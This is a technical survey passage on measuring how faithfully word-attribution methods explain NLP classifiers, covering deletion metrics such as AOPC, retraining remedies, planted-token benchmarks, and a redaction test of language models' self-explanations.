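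In both, $f$ is always computed for the label that the classifier chose for the full text. A good selection has high comprehensiveness, because removing the words weakens the prediction, and *low* sufficiency, because the words alone support the prediction almost as well as the full text.

Suppose a classifier gives a review a 0.95 probability of being positive. The probability falls to 0.80 when we delete the highest-scored word, to 0.55 when we delete the top two, and to 0.50 when we delete the top three. Comprehensiveness at three words is $0.95-0.50=0.45$. If the classifier gives a probability of 0.90 when it sees only those three words, sufficiency is $0.95-0.90=0.05$.

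The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) averages the falls along the way. Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, define it for up to $K$ deleted words as

$$\mathrm{AOPC}=\frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[f(x)-f(x_{-k})\big]$$

and then average over all the texts. The falls in the example are 0.15, 0.40 and 0.45, so the AOPC is $1.00/4=0.25$. Dividing by $K+1$ instead of $K$ makes sense if the undamaged text, with a fall of zero, counts as the first point on the curve.

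Papers define AOPC differently. Dividing by $K$ would give 0.33 for the same deletions. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) remove 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words and average the four results, which makes long and short texts easier to compare. An AOPC is hard to interpret without the formula, the number of deletions and the way of removing a word.

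Post-hoc accuracy is a coarser measure. It is the share of $M$ texts for which the classifier keeps its original prediction $\hat y$ when it receives only the top $k$ words:

$$\mathrm{accuracy}(k)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}\big[\hat y(x^{(m)}_{+k})=\hat y(x^{(m)})\big]$$

The score doesn't depend on the correct label, so a classifier that repeats its own mistakes scores 100%. An unchanged prediction counts the same whether its probability is 0.51 or 0.99.

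In the example, deleting the first word lowered the probability by 0.15, and then deleting the second lowered it by another 0.25, although the method ranked the first word higher. The ranking isn't necessarily wrong. If the words were "superb" and "wonderful", and either could support the prediction alone, the probability would fall more when the second was deleted because neither word would remain.

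All of these scores need a comparison with random deletion, because removing any words might weaken the prediction. The method's AOPC of 0.25 would be impressive if random deletions lowered the probability to only 0.93, 0.90 and 0.86, which gives an AOPC of 0.04. If they lowered it to 0.80, 0.60 and 0.50, their AOPC would be 0.24, and the method would be barely better than deleting words at random.

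### When the classifier has never seen a text with holes

The main objection to deletion tests is that a text with missing words is unlike the texts in the training data. The probability may fall because the classifier has lost a word it relied on, or because it responds unpredictably to strange input.

Crothers and colleagues show this with a phrase from a positive film review, "The beautiful images and solemn words". They ranked its words by integrated gradients and removed them in that order. In one version they replaced each word with a placeholder for unknown words, and in the other they cut it out. The table gives the probability of "positive":

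| Words removed so far | Placeholder | Cut out |
|---|---|---|
| none | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| beautiful | 97.6% | 98.6% |
| beautiful, images | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| beautiful, images, solemn | 71.7% | 88.0% |
| beautiful, images, solemn, The | 86.0% | 94.2% |
| everything except "words" | 94.8% | 94.6% |

The probability falls for three deletions and then rises again, until the classifier gives the single word "words" about a 95% probability of being a positive review. Over the first three deletions, the AOPC is 0.079 when placeholders replace the deleted words and 0.036 when the words are simply cut. Both columns use the same ranking of the words, so using placeholders instead of cuts more than doubled the score.

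Hooker and colleagues had already argued in 2019 that such a fall could come from lost information or from unfamiliar input, with no way to tell which. Hase and colleagues disagree. They argue that nothing is ambiguous for one trained classifier, since deleting the words changed its prediction. They think the problem is that people take the result to reflect what the classifier learned from its data. On input unlike that data, its output depends heavily on the random numbers it started from and on settings its designers chose for other reasons.

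Their example is a BERT model that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. To score a word, the test replaces it with BERT's mask token, which stands for a missing word. Because each input is a single word, the masked input is the same for every word in the dictionary. The model never had to classify the mask token during its sentiment training, so its output there is arbitrary, yet every importance score is a difference from that output. Training the same classifier several times from different random starts could show how much this matters. If the words' scores change a lot while the predictions on full texts stay the same, the scores probably reflect little of what the model learned from the data.

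Some replacements for deleted words disturb a classifier less than others. Hase and colleagues removed random words from sentences and measured how much accuracy BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, lost. The models lost relatively little accuracy when the mask token replaced the words or when the network was made to ignore their positions. Replacing embeddings with zeros was up to 10.45 percentage points worse than the mask token for BERT on film review sentences. Filling each gap with likely words from a language model and averaging the predictions often gave the worst results.

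That last result is surprising because the filled texts should look natural. But accuracy is an imperfect measure of how unnatural a text is. A language model could replace "superb" with "dreadful", and the classifier's input would then be a normal review with the opposite meaning.

The survey by Sarpong and Commey describes this as a choice between value functions, which define what the prediction should be when only some features are present. A single-reference value replaces each absent word with a fixed blank. A conditional value averages over the words that could stand there, given the ones that remain. A marginal value draws replacements without regard to the remaining words, so it equals the conditional value only if features are independent, which words in a sentence never are. Two deletion tests can therefore disagree because they define absence differently, even if both run without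 error.

Because damaged texts look strange, the scores are also easy to manipulate. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* describes a wrapper that detects whether a text is full or damaged and changes the classifier's confidence only for damaged ones. On a dataset of medical questions, the classifier's F1 on full texts stayed at 58.2, while comprehensiveness rose from 0.13 to 0.61 for attention weights. For random highlights it rose from 0.05 to 0.65, about four times what LIME had achieved with the unmodified classifier. Such a wrapper has to be built deliberately, but an ordinary classifier could also react to damaged texts in ways that raise or lower the score for reasons unrelated to the explanation.

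### Retraining after each deletion

One remedy is to train a new classifier on the texts with words deleted, so that such texts no longer differ from its training data. Hooker and colleagues proposed this for images and called it ROAR ("remove and retrain"). Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) adapted it to text in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* and changed one step.

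The original procedure scores the words once. It masks the top 10% in every text, trains a new classifier on the result and measures its performance, then repeats this with the top 20%, 30% and so on. If performance falls faster than it does with random masking, the scores are at least partly faithful. But a faithful method can still do badly on this test. For the review "The movie is great. I really liked it.", a classifier might use only "great", so a faithful method would highlight only that word. When "great" is masked, the new classifier learns to use "liked" instead, and performance hardly falls.

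The revised version, Recursive ROAR, scores the words again after each round with the newly trained classifier. In the second round "liked" gets a high score and disappears too. To summarise the result, let $p(r)$ be the performance when a share $r$ of the words is masked by score, and $b(r)$ the performance when the same share is masked at random. The relative area between the curves is

$$\mathrm{RACU}=\frac{\int_0^1 \big(b(r)-p(r)\big)\,dr}{\int_0^1 \big(b(r)-b(1)\big)\,dr}$$

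where steps of 10% approximate the integrals. A value of 100% means that performance collapses at the first step. Zero means that the scores are no better than chance, and a negative value means that they are worse.

Madsen, Meade and colleagues tested four attribution methods on eight datasets. Some of their results, as percentages, were:

| Dataset | Network | Attention | Gradient | Integrated gradients |
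|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | LSTM | 29.8 | 3.1 | 32.5 |
| | RoBERTa | not tested | 25.4 | 35.1 |
| SNLI sentence pairs | LSTM | 36.5 | 18.7 | −13.9 |
| | RoBERTa | not tested | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| bAbI-3 (questions about artificial stories) | LSTM | 77.7 | 73.0 | 25.9 |
| | RoBERTa | not tested | 34.0 | −27.9 |

On sentence pairs, integrated gradients did worse than chance for the LSTM but better than every other method for RoBERTa. On the artificial stories, they came last for both networks and did worse than chance for RoBERTa. They also took about 50 times as much computation as plain gradients. None of the methods here is a good general choice. Performance usually fell most over the first 10% or 20% of words deleted, so the order of the lower-ranked words is probably mostly noise.

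This remedy takes a lot of computation. With ten levels of masking and five random starts, each attribution method needs about 50 training runs per dataset, and every text must be scored again between runs. Methods that are slow to compute, such as Shapley values, are too slow to test this way.

A more basic limitation is that the test examines retrained classifiers rather than the one that someone wants to explain. Madsen and colleagues accept that it measures the faithfulness of a method for a type of network, averaged over many trained copies. Arguably, it shows whether the masked words carried information about the label that the remaining words don't, which is close to what word counts measure. If one classifier had picked up a quirk by an accident of training, the retrained copies might not share it, and the test would then give no credit to a method that correctly identified the quirk.

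Retraining can also leak labels. The benchmark calculates word scores for the correct label, because otherwise masking could remove the causes of mistakes and improve performance. Suppose that "and" is slightly more common in positive reviews, and that a method highlights it there but not in negative ones. After masking, every "and" that remains is in a negative review, so the retrained classifier can use the word as a perfect sign of one. This resembles encoding, since the choice of words reveals the label. Madsen, Meade and colleagues argue that the leak can only make a method look less faithful than it is. If so, the leak doesn't undermine a high faithfulness score, but it could distort a comparison between two methods, because one may leak more than the other.

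### Training the classifier to expect missing words

A remedy that takes less computation is to train the classifier once to handle missing words, before applying any attribution method. Hase and colleagues add a copy of every text to the training data, with the same label but only 5% to 50% of its words, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets. When random words were missing at test time, the classifiers trained this way were up to 22.9 points more accurate than ordinary ones.

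Their deletion scores also changed. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about passages, average comprehensiveness was:

| How the words were chosen | Ordinary classifier | Prepared classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 16.8 | 12.2 |
| LIME | 52.0 | 36.3 |
| Best of many random selections | 55.8 | 31.6 |
| Parallel local search | 72.8 | 47.8 |

For each text, the third row uses whichever of many random sets of words gave the largest fall, so it is not a random-deletion baseline. Parallel local search starts from ten random sets and improves each one by small changes. Both methods search directly for a high score on the test, so their good results are unsurprising. It is more surprising that random guessing with a budget of about 1,000 runs beats LIME on the ordinary classifier. LIME is ahead on the prepared classifier, though the margins of error overlap.

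Hase and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs had inflated the ordinary classifier's scores, since it is easier to find a deletion that disrupts a classifier than one that removes its evidence. That probably explains most of the drop from 52.0 to 36.3, but some of it may reflect a real difference in how the two classifiers work. Training on texts that lack at least half their words pushes a classifier to use every available clue, and a classifier that relies on many words should be harder to disrupt by deleting a few.

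In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) leave half of each training batch intact and mask a random share of the words, from 0% to 100%, in each remaining text. Across 16 datasets, average performance on full texts did not fall. Training took about twice as many passes through the data, and it sometimes failed to converge on two artificial datasets.

They also checked whether the damaged texts were still unusual inputs for the classifier. The check compares the numbers inside the network for a damaged text with their usual range on randomly masked validation texts, and gives a p-value for the hypothesis that the text is not unusual. Highlighted words are not a random selection, so training with random masks may not prepare a classifier for losing its best evidence. The check found almost nothing unusual after the special training, but often did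 after ordinary training. Passing it can't prove that the texts are like those the classifier has handled before, but most deletion tests don't include such a check.

The deletion test examines the same classifier that people will use, without retraining it. On film review sentences, the relative area between the curves was 40% for gradients and 45% for integrated gradients without their signs. It was 106% for integrated gradients with signs, 171% for deleting one word at a time and 187% for a search that optimises the test score.

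A signed method can score above 100%, even though 100% was supposed to be the result of removing all information at once, because it separates words that support the label from words that oppose it. In a mixed review with a positive label, it can remove all the praise and leave the complaints. The classifier will then confidently predict "negative", which is worse than guessing. Madsen and colleagues let the reader decide whether comparing signed and unsigned methods is fair. It seems fair if the purpose is to explain a particular label, because highlighting a complaint does little to explain a positive prediction.

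Deletion-based methods score high partly because they measure a word's importance the same way the test does, by deleting it. The result could still be correct, but the agreement between method and test is weaker evidence than it looks. Results from texts with known decisive words would be more independent.

### Removing only a few words at a time

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, combine special training with gentler deletions. They fine-tune a copy of the classifier on texts that have lost up to a share $\beta$ of their words at random. The test then removes a random part of the highlighted words and never exceeds the same limit. If a text has $n$ words and the method highlights $s$ of them, the number removed is

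$$\min(\alpha s,\ \beta n)$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of the highlighted words that one would like to remove. For a text of 100 words with 30 highlighted, $\alpha=0.5$ would remove 15, but $\beta=0.1$ reduces this to 10. Repeating the draw many times gives the probability that the classifier is still right, and the score is how far this falls below its result on the full text.

The same fine-tuned copy can be used to test every attribution method, so comparing ten methods takes little more training than testing one. Fine-tuning also doesn't use any method's selections, which prevents the label leak that affects retraining. But the copy's weights differ from those of the original classifier.

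Gentle deletion works poorly when evidence is redundant. Suppose a method highlights ten words, including "superb" and "wonderful", and either of those two is enough for the prediction. If each draw removes five of the ten, both words disappear in only 22% of the draws. The classifier usually still has one of them, so even a perfect explanation would get a low score.

To test their measure, F-Fidelity, Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of random noise to the output of a good attribution method, so they knew in advance how the resulting versions should rank. They report that F-Fidelity recovered this ranking better than earlier measures on images, time series and text. They also report that the plain deletion test sometimes ranked completely random explanations above ones that matched the known answer. This is useful evidence, though real attribution methods differ in more ways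 than their amount of noise.

A more recent approach is to train a language model on texts with missing words from the start. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, which learns to reconstruct texts with randomly masked tokens. It therefore learns a representation of "no information at this position", and they say that inputs with words removed resemble its training data by construction. The model has 8 billion parameters, so the approach is no longer limited to small classifiers. They report average benchmark performance within about 10% of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. The training masks are random, however, so it would still be worth checking that inputs without the most important words also resemble the training data.

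### Why two classifiers' scores are not comparable

Researchers have also used deletion tests to compare two classifiers. They apply the same attribution method to both and call the one with the higher score more interpretable. Crothers and colleagues argue that this is a mistake.

They masked words in order of importance until the prediction changed, and recorded the share of words this required. Their fidelity score is 100% minus the average share, so a high score means that a few deletions were enough. They applied the test to BERT and RoBERTa on four datasets:

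| | Film review sentences | Wikipedia comments (toxic or not) | News comments (toxic or not) | Tweets about climate change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, BERT | 91.0 | 90.3 | 83.6 | 65.0 |
| F1, RoBERTa | 92.0 | 90.7 | 83.0 | 74.6 |
| Fidelity, BERT | 49.1 | 30.4 | 10.3 | 67.8 |
| Fidelity, RoBERTa | 45.5 | 11.8 | 5.0 | 72.2 |
| Prediction never changed, BERT | 35.0% | 9.0% | 88.0% | 5.5% |
| Prediction never changed, RoBERTa | 35.5% | 86.0% | 94.0% | 14.0% |

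On the Wikipedia comments, the two classifiers are about equally good, but BERT's fidelity is more than twice RoBERTa's. The last two rows show why. About 91% of these comments are inoffensive, and deleting words from an inoffensive comment should not make it toxic. RoBERTa kept its prediction for 86% of the comments however many words were deleted. BERT changed its prediction for 91% of them, so it must have called most of the inoffensive comments toxic once enough words were deleted, a defect that raises its fidelity.

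The average also obscures how well the attributions worked where the test made sense. A comment whose prediction never changes has a fidelity of zero, so RoBERTa's 11.8 must come from the other 14% of comments, which average about 84. For these, masking roughly 16% of the words was enough to change the prediction. Many of them may be toxic comments in which the method found the insult.

Training can also change these scores substantially. Crothers and colleagues retrained the classifiers on texts that an attacker had altered to cause errors. For BERT on the news comments, fidelity on ordinary texts rose from 10.3 to between 32.1 and 80.5, depending on the type of attack. On film review sentences, it stayed between 45.4 and 49.9. They suggest calling fidelity "sensitivity to iterative masking", which describes what the test measures without implying that a higher score is better.

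AOPC has the same problem. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) uses simple artificial models to show that a classifier's inner workings set the highest and lowest AOPC that any ranking of the words can achieve. Take a text with the three words "superb", "wonderful" and "film", and two classifiers that both give it a 0.95 probability of being positive. For the first classifier, either word of praise is enough to keep the probability at 0.95, and it falls to 0.50 only when both are gone. The second needs both words, and its probability falls to 0.50 as soon as one is missing. With the sum of the falls divided by 4, the possible scores are:

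| | Worst ranking | Best ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Either word is enough | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Both words are necessary | 0.23 | 0.34 |

A score of 0.23 is perfect for the first classifier and the worst possible for the second. The proposed remedy rescales each score to its own classifier's limits:

$$\mathrm{NAOPC}=\frac{\mathrm{AOPC}-\mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}}{\mathrm{AOPC}_{\max}-\mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}}$$

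After rescaling, the two scores of 0.23 become 1 and 0. Finding the exact limits requires trying every order of deletion, which means 6 orders for three words but over 3.6 million for ten. Real texts therefore require an approximate search, and *Normalized AOPC* acknowledges that the amount of computation is a drawback. Rescaling also does not solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs, because the limits come from the same damaged texts as the scores.

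Comparing two attribution methods on the same classifier is much safer, because the classifier's limits and its response to missing words are the same for both. Even then, deleting the words chosen by one method may leave stranger texts than deleting those chosen by the other.

### Redacting the words that a language model names

A deletion test can also check the words that a language model names as the reasons for its answer. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) introduces a version that needs only the model's written answers. Other researchers had earlier asked ChatGPT to state its confidence as a number and to score every word, but the numbers were poorly calibrated and the model tended not to classify texts with missing information. The new test uses this tendency as evidence of whether the named words were the reasons for the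 answer.

The model first classifies a text and may answer "unknown". It then lists the most important words, "such that without these words the sentiment can not be determined". A program replaces those words with "redacted", and the model classifies the result in a new conversation that doesn't contain its earlier answer. The explanation counts as faithful if the model can no longer classify the text. In a second version, the model redacts the text itself.

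The test covered five openly available models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and used only texts that the model had classified correctly. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 named words faithfully for RTE sentence pairs and simple artificial stories, but not for film reviews or longer stories with multiple-choice questions. The much smaller Mistral did far better than every other model on film reviews. When the models redacted the texts themselves, the larger Falcon generally did best on film reviews and longer stories. Rewording the prompts made little difference for Llama 2, the only model tested with reworded prompts.

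Madsen and colleagues conclude that such explanations should not be trusted in general. The results support this, but a model can fail the test either because it named words that played no part in its answer or because it named some of the right words and missed others. A long film review might contain a dozen words of praise, and a list of five would fail even if all five had mattered. This is less of a problem with the artificial stories, where only two words, a person and a place, decide the answer.

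Success is also ambiguous, because a model that answers "unknown" whenever it detects a redaction would pass with any list of words. Redacting the same number of random words would reveal this behavior. AOPC needs a random baseline for the same reason.

These models date from 2023 and are now far behind the strongest ones, so the rankings are mainly of historical interest. Patil's 2025 experiment with DeepSeek-R1 is more recent but tests something different, because Patil removed words that a linear classifier had favoured rather than the words DeepSeek had named. The redaction test requires no access to a model's internals, so anyone can run it on a current model.

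## Checking a method where the decisive words are known

If deleting the highlighted words barely changes a prediction, the attribution method may have picked the wrong words, or the classifier may respond oddly to damaged text. We can separate these explanations by deciding in advance which words determine the label. Suppose we add one made-up token to every positive review in a dataset and a different one to every negative review, and a classifier trained on these reviews labels nearly all of them correctly. If nothing else in the reviews could have produced that accuracy, the classifier must be using the tokens, and a method that doesn't highlight them is wrong.

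Planting evidence does not force a classifier to use it. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, re-examined an image study that had put dogs and birds on backgrounds that always matched the label. The study treated the background as the only correct thing to highlight. But a model trained on those images was accurate with either the background or the animal alone, so highlighting the animal could have been correct too.

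Their solution is to make the natural evidence unreliable. They keep each text's label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, then plant words that match the new label. A classifier that ignores the planted words has an expected accuracy of at most $p^*=\max(r,1-r)$. On $N$ test texts, its chance of reaching an accuracy of $p$ or more by luck is at most

$$\sum_{n=\lfloor pN\rfloor}^{N}\binom{N}{n}(p^*)^n(1-p^*)^{N-n}$$

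With $r=0.5$ and 1,000 texts, even 55% accuracy would happen by luck only about once in a thousand tries, and 97% practically never.

Planting a token for every label also helps. If only positive reviews contained one, the classifier could recognise negative reviews by its absence, and those reviews would have no decisive word to highlight.

### Planting a rule and checking that the classifier follows it

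In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) copy some texts from a real dataset, insert tokens that occur nowhere else in it, and label each copy according to a rule about those tokens, regardless of what the text says. They add the copies to the original dataset, making it 20% larger, so the classifier has to learn both the original task and the rule.

They used three rules:

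- **Single token.** "#0" means label 0 and "#1" means label 1.
- **Token in context.** "#0" and "#1" have these meanings only if a third special token is also present.
- **Ordered pair.** Both tokens are present, and the one that comes first gives the label.

Shortcuts in real data can resemble the last two. Other researchers had found that when a review contains a rating such as "3 out of 10", BERT classifiers trained on IMDB largely ignore the rest of the review. The "3" means little without "out of 10" after it.

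Bastings and colleagues applied each rule to short film review sentences (SST-2, about 20 tokens each), full IMDB reviews (about ten times longer) and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They trained an LSTM and a BERT model on each of the nine combinations. To check that a classifier had learned the rule, they tested it on texts that all contained planted tokens. These classifiers scored at least 99.7%, while classifiers trained on the original data scored 50% on the same texts. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 percentage points on average.

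This check is convincing for single tokens but incomplete for the other rules. Every text in the special test set contains all the tokens that its rule requires, so a classifier that only checked which of "#0" and "#1" came first would also score 100%. A method that highlighted only the one that came first would then be right about that classifier. Bastings and colleagues discourage classifiers from learning only part of a rule by putting lone tokens into some ordinary training texts without changing the labels, but the accuracies they report don't show whether this worked.

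### Counting the planted tokens at the top of the ranking

The main measure is precision at $k$, where $k$ is the number of planted tokens that matter. If $G(x)$ is the set of those tokens in text $x$ and $T_k(x)$ is the set of the $k$ highest-scored tokens, then over a test set $D$

$$\mathrm{precision@}k=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\frac{|T_k(x)\cap G(x)|}{k}$$

A second measure, the rank, is how far down the ranking one must go to find all the planted tokens. Take a review sentence with an ordered pair, "A slow #0 but charming #1 film", and two attribution methods:

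| | A | slow | #0 | but | charming | #1 | film |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Method B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Both methods put "#0" and "charming" in the top two, so precision at 2 is 1/2 for both. But the rank is 3 for method A, which puts "#1" third, and 7 for method B, which puts it last. A reader would find the whole rule in the first three tokens of method A's list but would have to read all seven of method B's.

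A random ranking of these seven tokens would have an average precision of 2/7, or 0.29. For a 200-token review, it would be 0.01. A precision of 0.35 on IMDB is therefore far better than chance, but a developer who looked at only the top two words would usually miss part of the rule.

### The best method depends on the classifier and the rule

These are some of the precisions for IMDB reviews:

| | LSTM: single token | LSTM: in context | LSTM: ordered pair | BERT: single token | BERT: in context | BERT: ordered pair |
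|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of unknown-word or mask tokens | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

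With a single token and an LSTM, every method looks excellent. The methods differ only on the harder rules, and how they differ depends on the network. The size of the gradient works best for BERT, but for the LSTM it typically finds only half of the planted tokens. The LSTM probably uses more than that half, because on the ordered-pair rule, gradient times input ranks 81% of the planted tokens in its top two. The reviews are about 200 words long, so a method would be unlikely to rank so many planted tokens that high if the LSTM didn't use them.

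Precision also depends on the dataset. For the LSTM and a single token, the gradient norm's precision was 1.00 on IMDB but 0.37 on the Wikipedia comments. Small choices within a method can affect precision as much as the choice of method. Averaging BERT's gradient values instead of taking their norm lowered precision to between 0.34 and 0.46, which fits the poor agreement with human rationales that Atanasova and colleagues found for averaged products. Increasing the number of altered texts in LIME from 100 to 3,000 raised its precision for BERT on the ordered pairs in IMDB from 0.44 to 0.71. Using 1,000 steps instead of 100 in integrated gradients made little difference.

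Bastings and colleagues suggest that the gradient may be less noisy in BERT because of residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, but this is a guess. They recommend the gradient norm for finding simple token rules in BERT. That seems justified for this purpose, though the results come from a single trained copy of each classifier, and another copy might give somewhat different numbers.

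### Decoys among ordinary words

Zhou and colleagues planted ordinary words instead of invented tokens. They gave 12,000 beer reviews random labels and changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in reviews labeled negative. An LSTM with attention was over 97% accurate, so it had to be using the articles. But the articles received only 8.6% of the attention, close to their 7.9% share of the words.

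In a harder version, the articles in one half of each review matched the label, while those in the other half were decoys, either all "a" or all "the" at random. Across 11 training runs with the informative articles in the first half, the informative articles received an average of 15.9% of the attention, with a standard deviation of 25.7 points. In one run they received nearly all of it. Someone who had trained only that classifier would have concluded that attention was an excellent explanation, so tests based on a single run deserve some caution.

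Rationale models did better. Zhou and colleagues tested two of them, the extractor by Lei and colleagues and a later one by Bastings and colleagues that can produce exact zeros. They removed the penalty for broken-up selections because articles are scattered through a review, and they set a target for the share of words selected. Without decoys, both models selected the articles almost perfectly, except that the later extractor tended to select the first few words of a review when the target was lowest.

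With decoys, the selections still consisted almost entirely of articles, but Lei and colleagues' extractor in particular missed some informative articles and chose decoys instead. A reader would wrongly conclude that the decoys had affected the prediction. The selection must contain enough information for the prediction, but it can also include words that the predictor ignores.

None of these tests included VMASK or IBA. VMASK would fail the decoy test because it gives every "the" the same score, whether or not it comes from the informative half of the review. IBA could in principle distinguish the halves, since it scores positions.

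### Documents made from sentences of known origin

Researchers can also know roughly where the evidence is without planting artificial tokens. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, split test documents into sentences, shuffled them and joined them in groups of ten. If a classifier labels such a hybrid document "electronics", the attribution method gets a point when its highest-scored word is in a sentence from an electronics post.

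They also used a grammatical task in which the decisive word is usually known. The classifier sees the words before a verb and predicts whether the verb is singular or plural, so the highest-scored word should be the subject. The table gives the share of points that several methods won, counting only correct predictions for the verb task:

| | Yelp reviews, LSTM | Newsgroups, LSTM | Newsgroups, CNN | Subject of the verb, LSTM |
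|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Gradient times input | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| LRP | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| LIMSSE | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.67 |

LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation) passes the output score back through the network, and each unit divides its share among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. LIMSSE, a version of LIME that Poerner and colleagues designed for text, classifies pieces of one to six consecutive words instead of texts with words removed at random.

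LIMSSE did best on hybrid documents but poorly on the verb task, where always picking the word directly before the verb would have scored 0.66. A six-word piece of text often can't contain both the subject and the words between it and the verb. The best method for cases where short phrases decide the label can therefore be a bad choice when distant words decide it.

The gradient norm, which found planted tokens in BERT so well, did no better than chance with the Yelp LSTM. Poerner and colleagues point out that a norm has no sign, so it can't separate evidence for a label from evidence against it. This probably matters more in a hybrid document, which usually contains both, than in a text where a planted token determines the label regardless of the other words. They didn't test BERT, whose gradient norm might also do worse on hybrid documents.

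A sentence's source document is only a rough guide to which label the sentence supports. A positive review can contain a complaint, and many of its sentences will be neutral. Poerner and colleagues therefore trust comparisons between methods more than the absolute scores. On Yelp, methods also have little room to improve on chance, since a random word already scores 0.70.

One example shows why the source of a text can be a better guide to which words are relevant than a human annotator. LRP highlighted the surname "Kolstad" in an electronics post, but the annotator had not marked it. The name occurs 13 times in the collection, 11 of them in electronics posts, so the highlight is probably correct and the classifier has learned to associate the name with electronics.

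### Randomising the classifier's weights

Another check, which doesn't require knowing the decisive words, is to replace some of the classifier's trained weights with random numbers. This erases part of what the classifier learned, so the attribution scores should change. If they stay the same, the method can't be describing what the classifier learned. But passing this check proves little, because a method that assigned new random scores every time would pass too.

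Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, applied it to input marginalisation. This method replaces a word with a language model's guesses and averages the predictions, which avoids leaving a hole in the text. If $f$ is the classifier's probability for the label, $x_{-i}$ the text without word $i$, and $p(w\mid x_{-i})$ the language model's probability for a replacement $w$, the score is

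$$a_i=\operatorname{logodds} f(x)-\operatorname{logodds}\sum_w p(w\mid x_{-i})\,f(x_{-i},w)$$

The guesses include the original word. Let $q$ be its probability and $m$ the average prediction with the other guesses. The average then differs from the original prediction by

$$f(x)-\big[q f(x)+(1-q)m\big]=(1-q)\big(f(x)-m\big)$$

which can't be larger than $1-q$. In a positive review that calls a film "a good stepping stone", the language model gave "stepping" a probability of 0.979. No classifier could therefore produce a difference of more than 0.021 for that word, however much it relied on it.

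In a sentence about hot air balloons, the scores for "hot", "air" and "balloons" were near zero and stayed there when Pham and colleagues randomised the classifier's last layer three times. The fault is in the method, not the classifier. It affects many words, because the language model predicted the exact missing word in 49% to 65% of cases, depending on the dataset. The limit applies to probabilities, but the scores are log-odds, which magnify differences near 0 and 1. A predictable word could therefore still get a noticeable score if the classifier is very confident.

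The averages are weaker evidence than the examples and the formula. On SST-2, 62% of input marginalisation's word scores changed sign after randomisation, compared with 71% when the method simply deleted each word. The standard deviations were about 17 points, and random signs would change only half the time, so a higher percentage isn't clearly better. Input marginalisation's scores also changed less in size, by 0.31 on average against 0.46, but they were smaller to begin with.

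Pham and colleagues also found that input marginalisation was the best of four methods in a deletion test that replaced deleted words with the language model's predictions, and the worst in one that deleted words without replacing them. A test with a planted token would not favour one method over another in this way.

### Inserting sentiment words to test SHAP

More recent work has scored features inside language models instead of words. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) used GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, re-expressed the model's activations as 32,768 features, only a few of which are active at a time. They trained a simple classifier on these features to predict the sentiment of SST-2 sentences, and scored each feature with SHAP, a family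 of methods based on Shapley values.

They then made 100 pairs of sentences for each of two edits. One edit deleted the only sentiment word in a sentence, and the other added a clause such as "it was wonderful" to a sentence with no sentiment words. Features whose activation changed between the two versions must represent part of the edit, so they should score higher than randomly chosen features. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a changed feature scores higher than an unchanged one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

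| | Sentiment word added | Sentiment word deleted |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP scores for the individual sentence | 0.792 | 0.520 |
| SHAP scores averaged over many sentences | 0.792 | 0.509 |
| Weights of the simple classifier | 0.610 | 0.503 |

Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that attribution detects the presence of an influence better than its absence. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. Zhou and colleagues had similarly found that attribution methods for images often detected a watermark better than its absence.

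But the two edits differ in other ways. The added word always comes at the end of the sentence, where the features were also measured, while a deleted word could be anywhere. The averaged scores, which are the same for every sentence, did exactly as well as the individual ones. So the 0.792 is not evidence that SHAP found what had changed in a particular sentence. It could mostly reflect features that respond to any added clause of this form.

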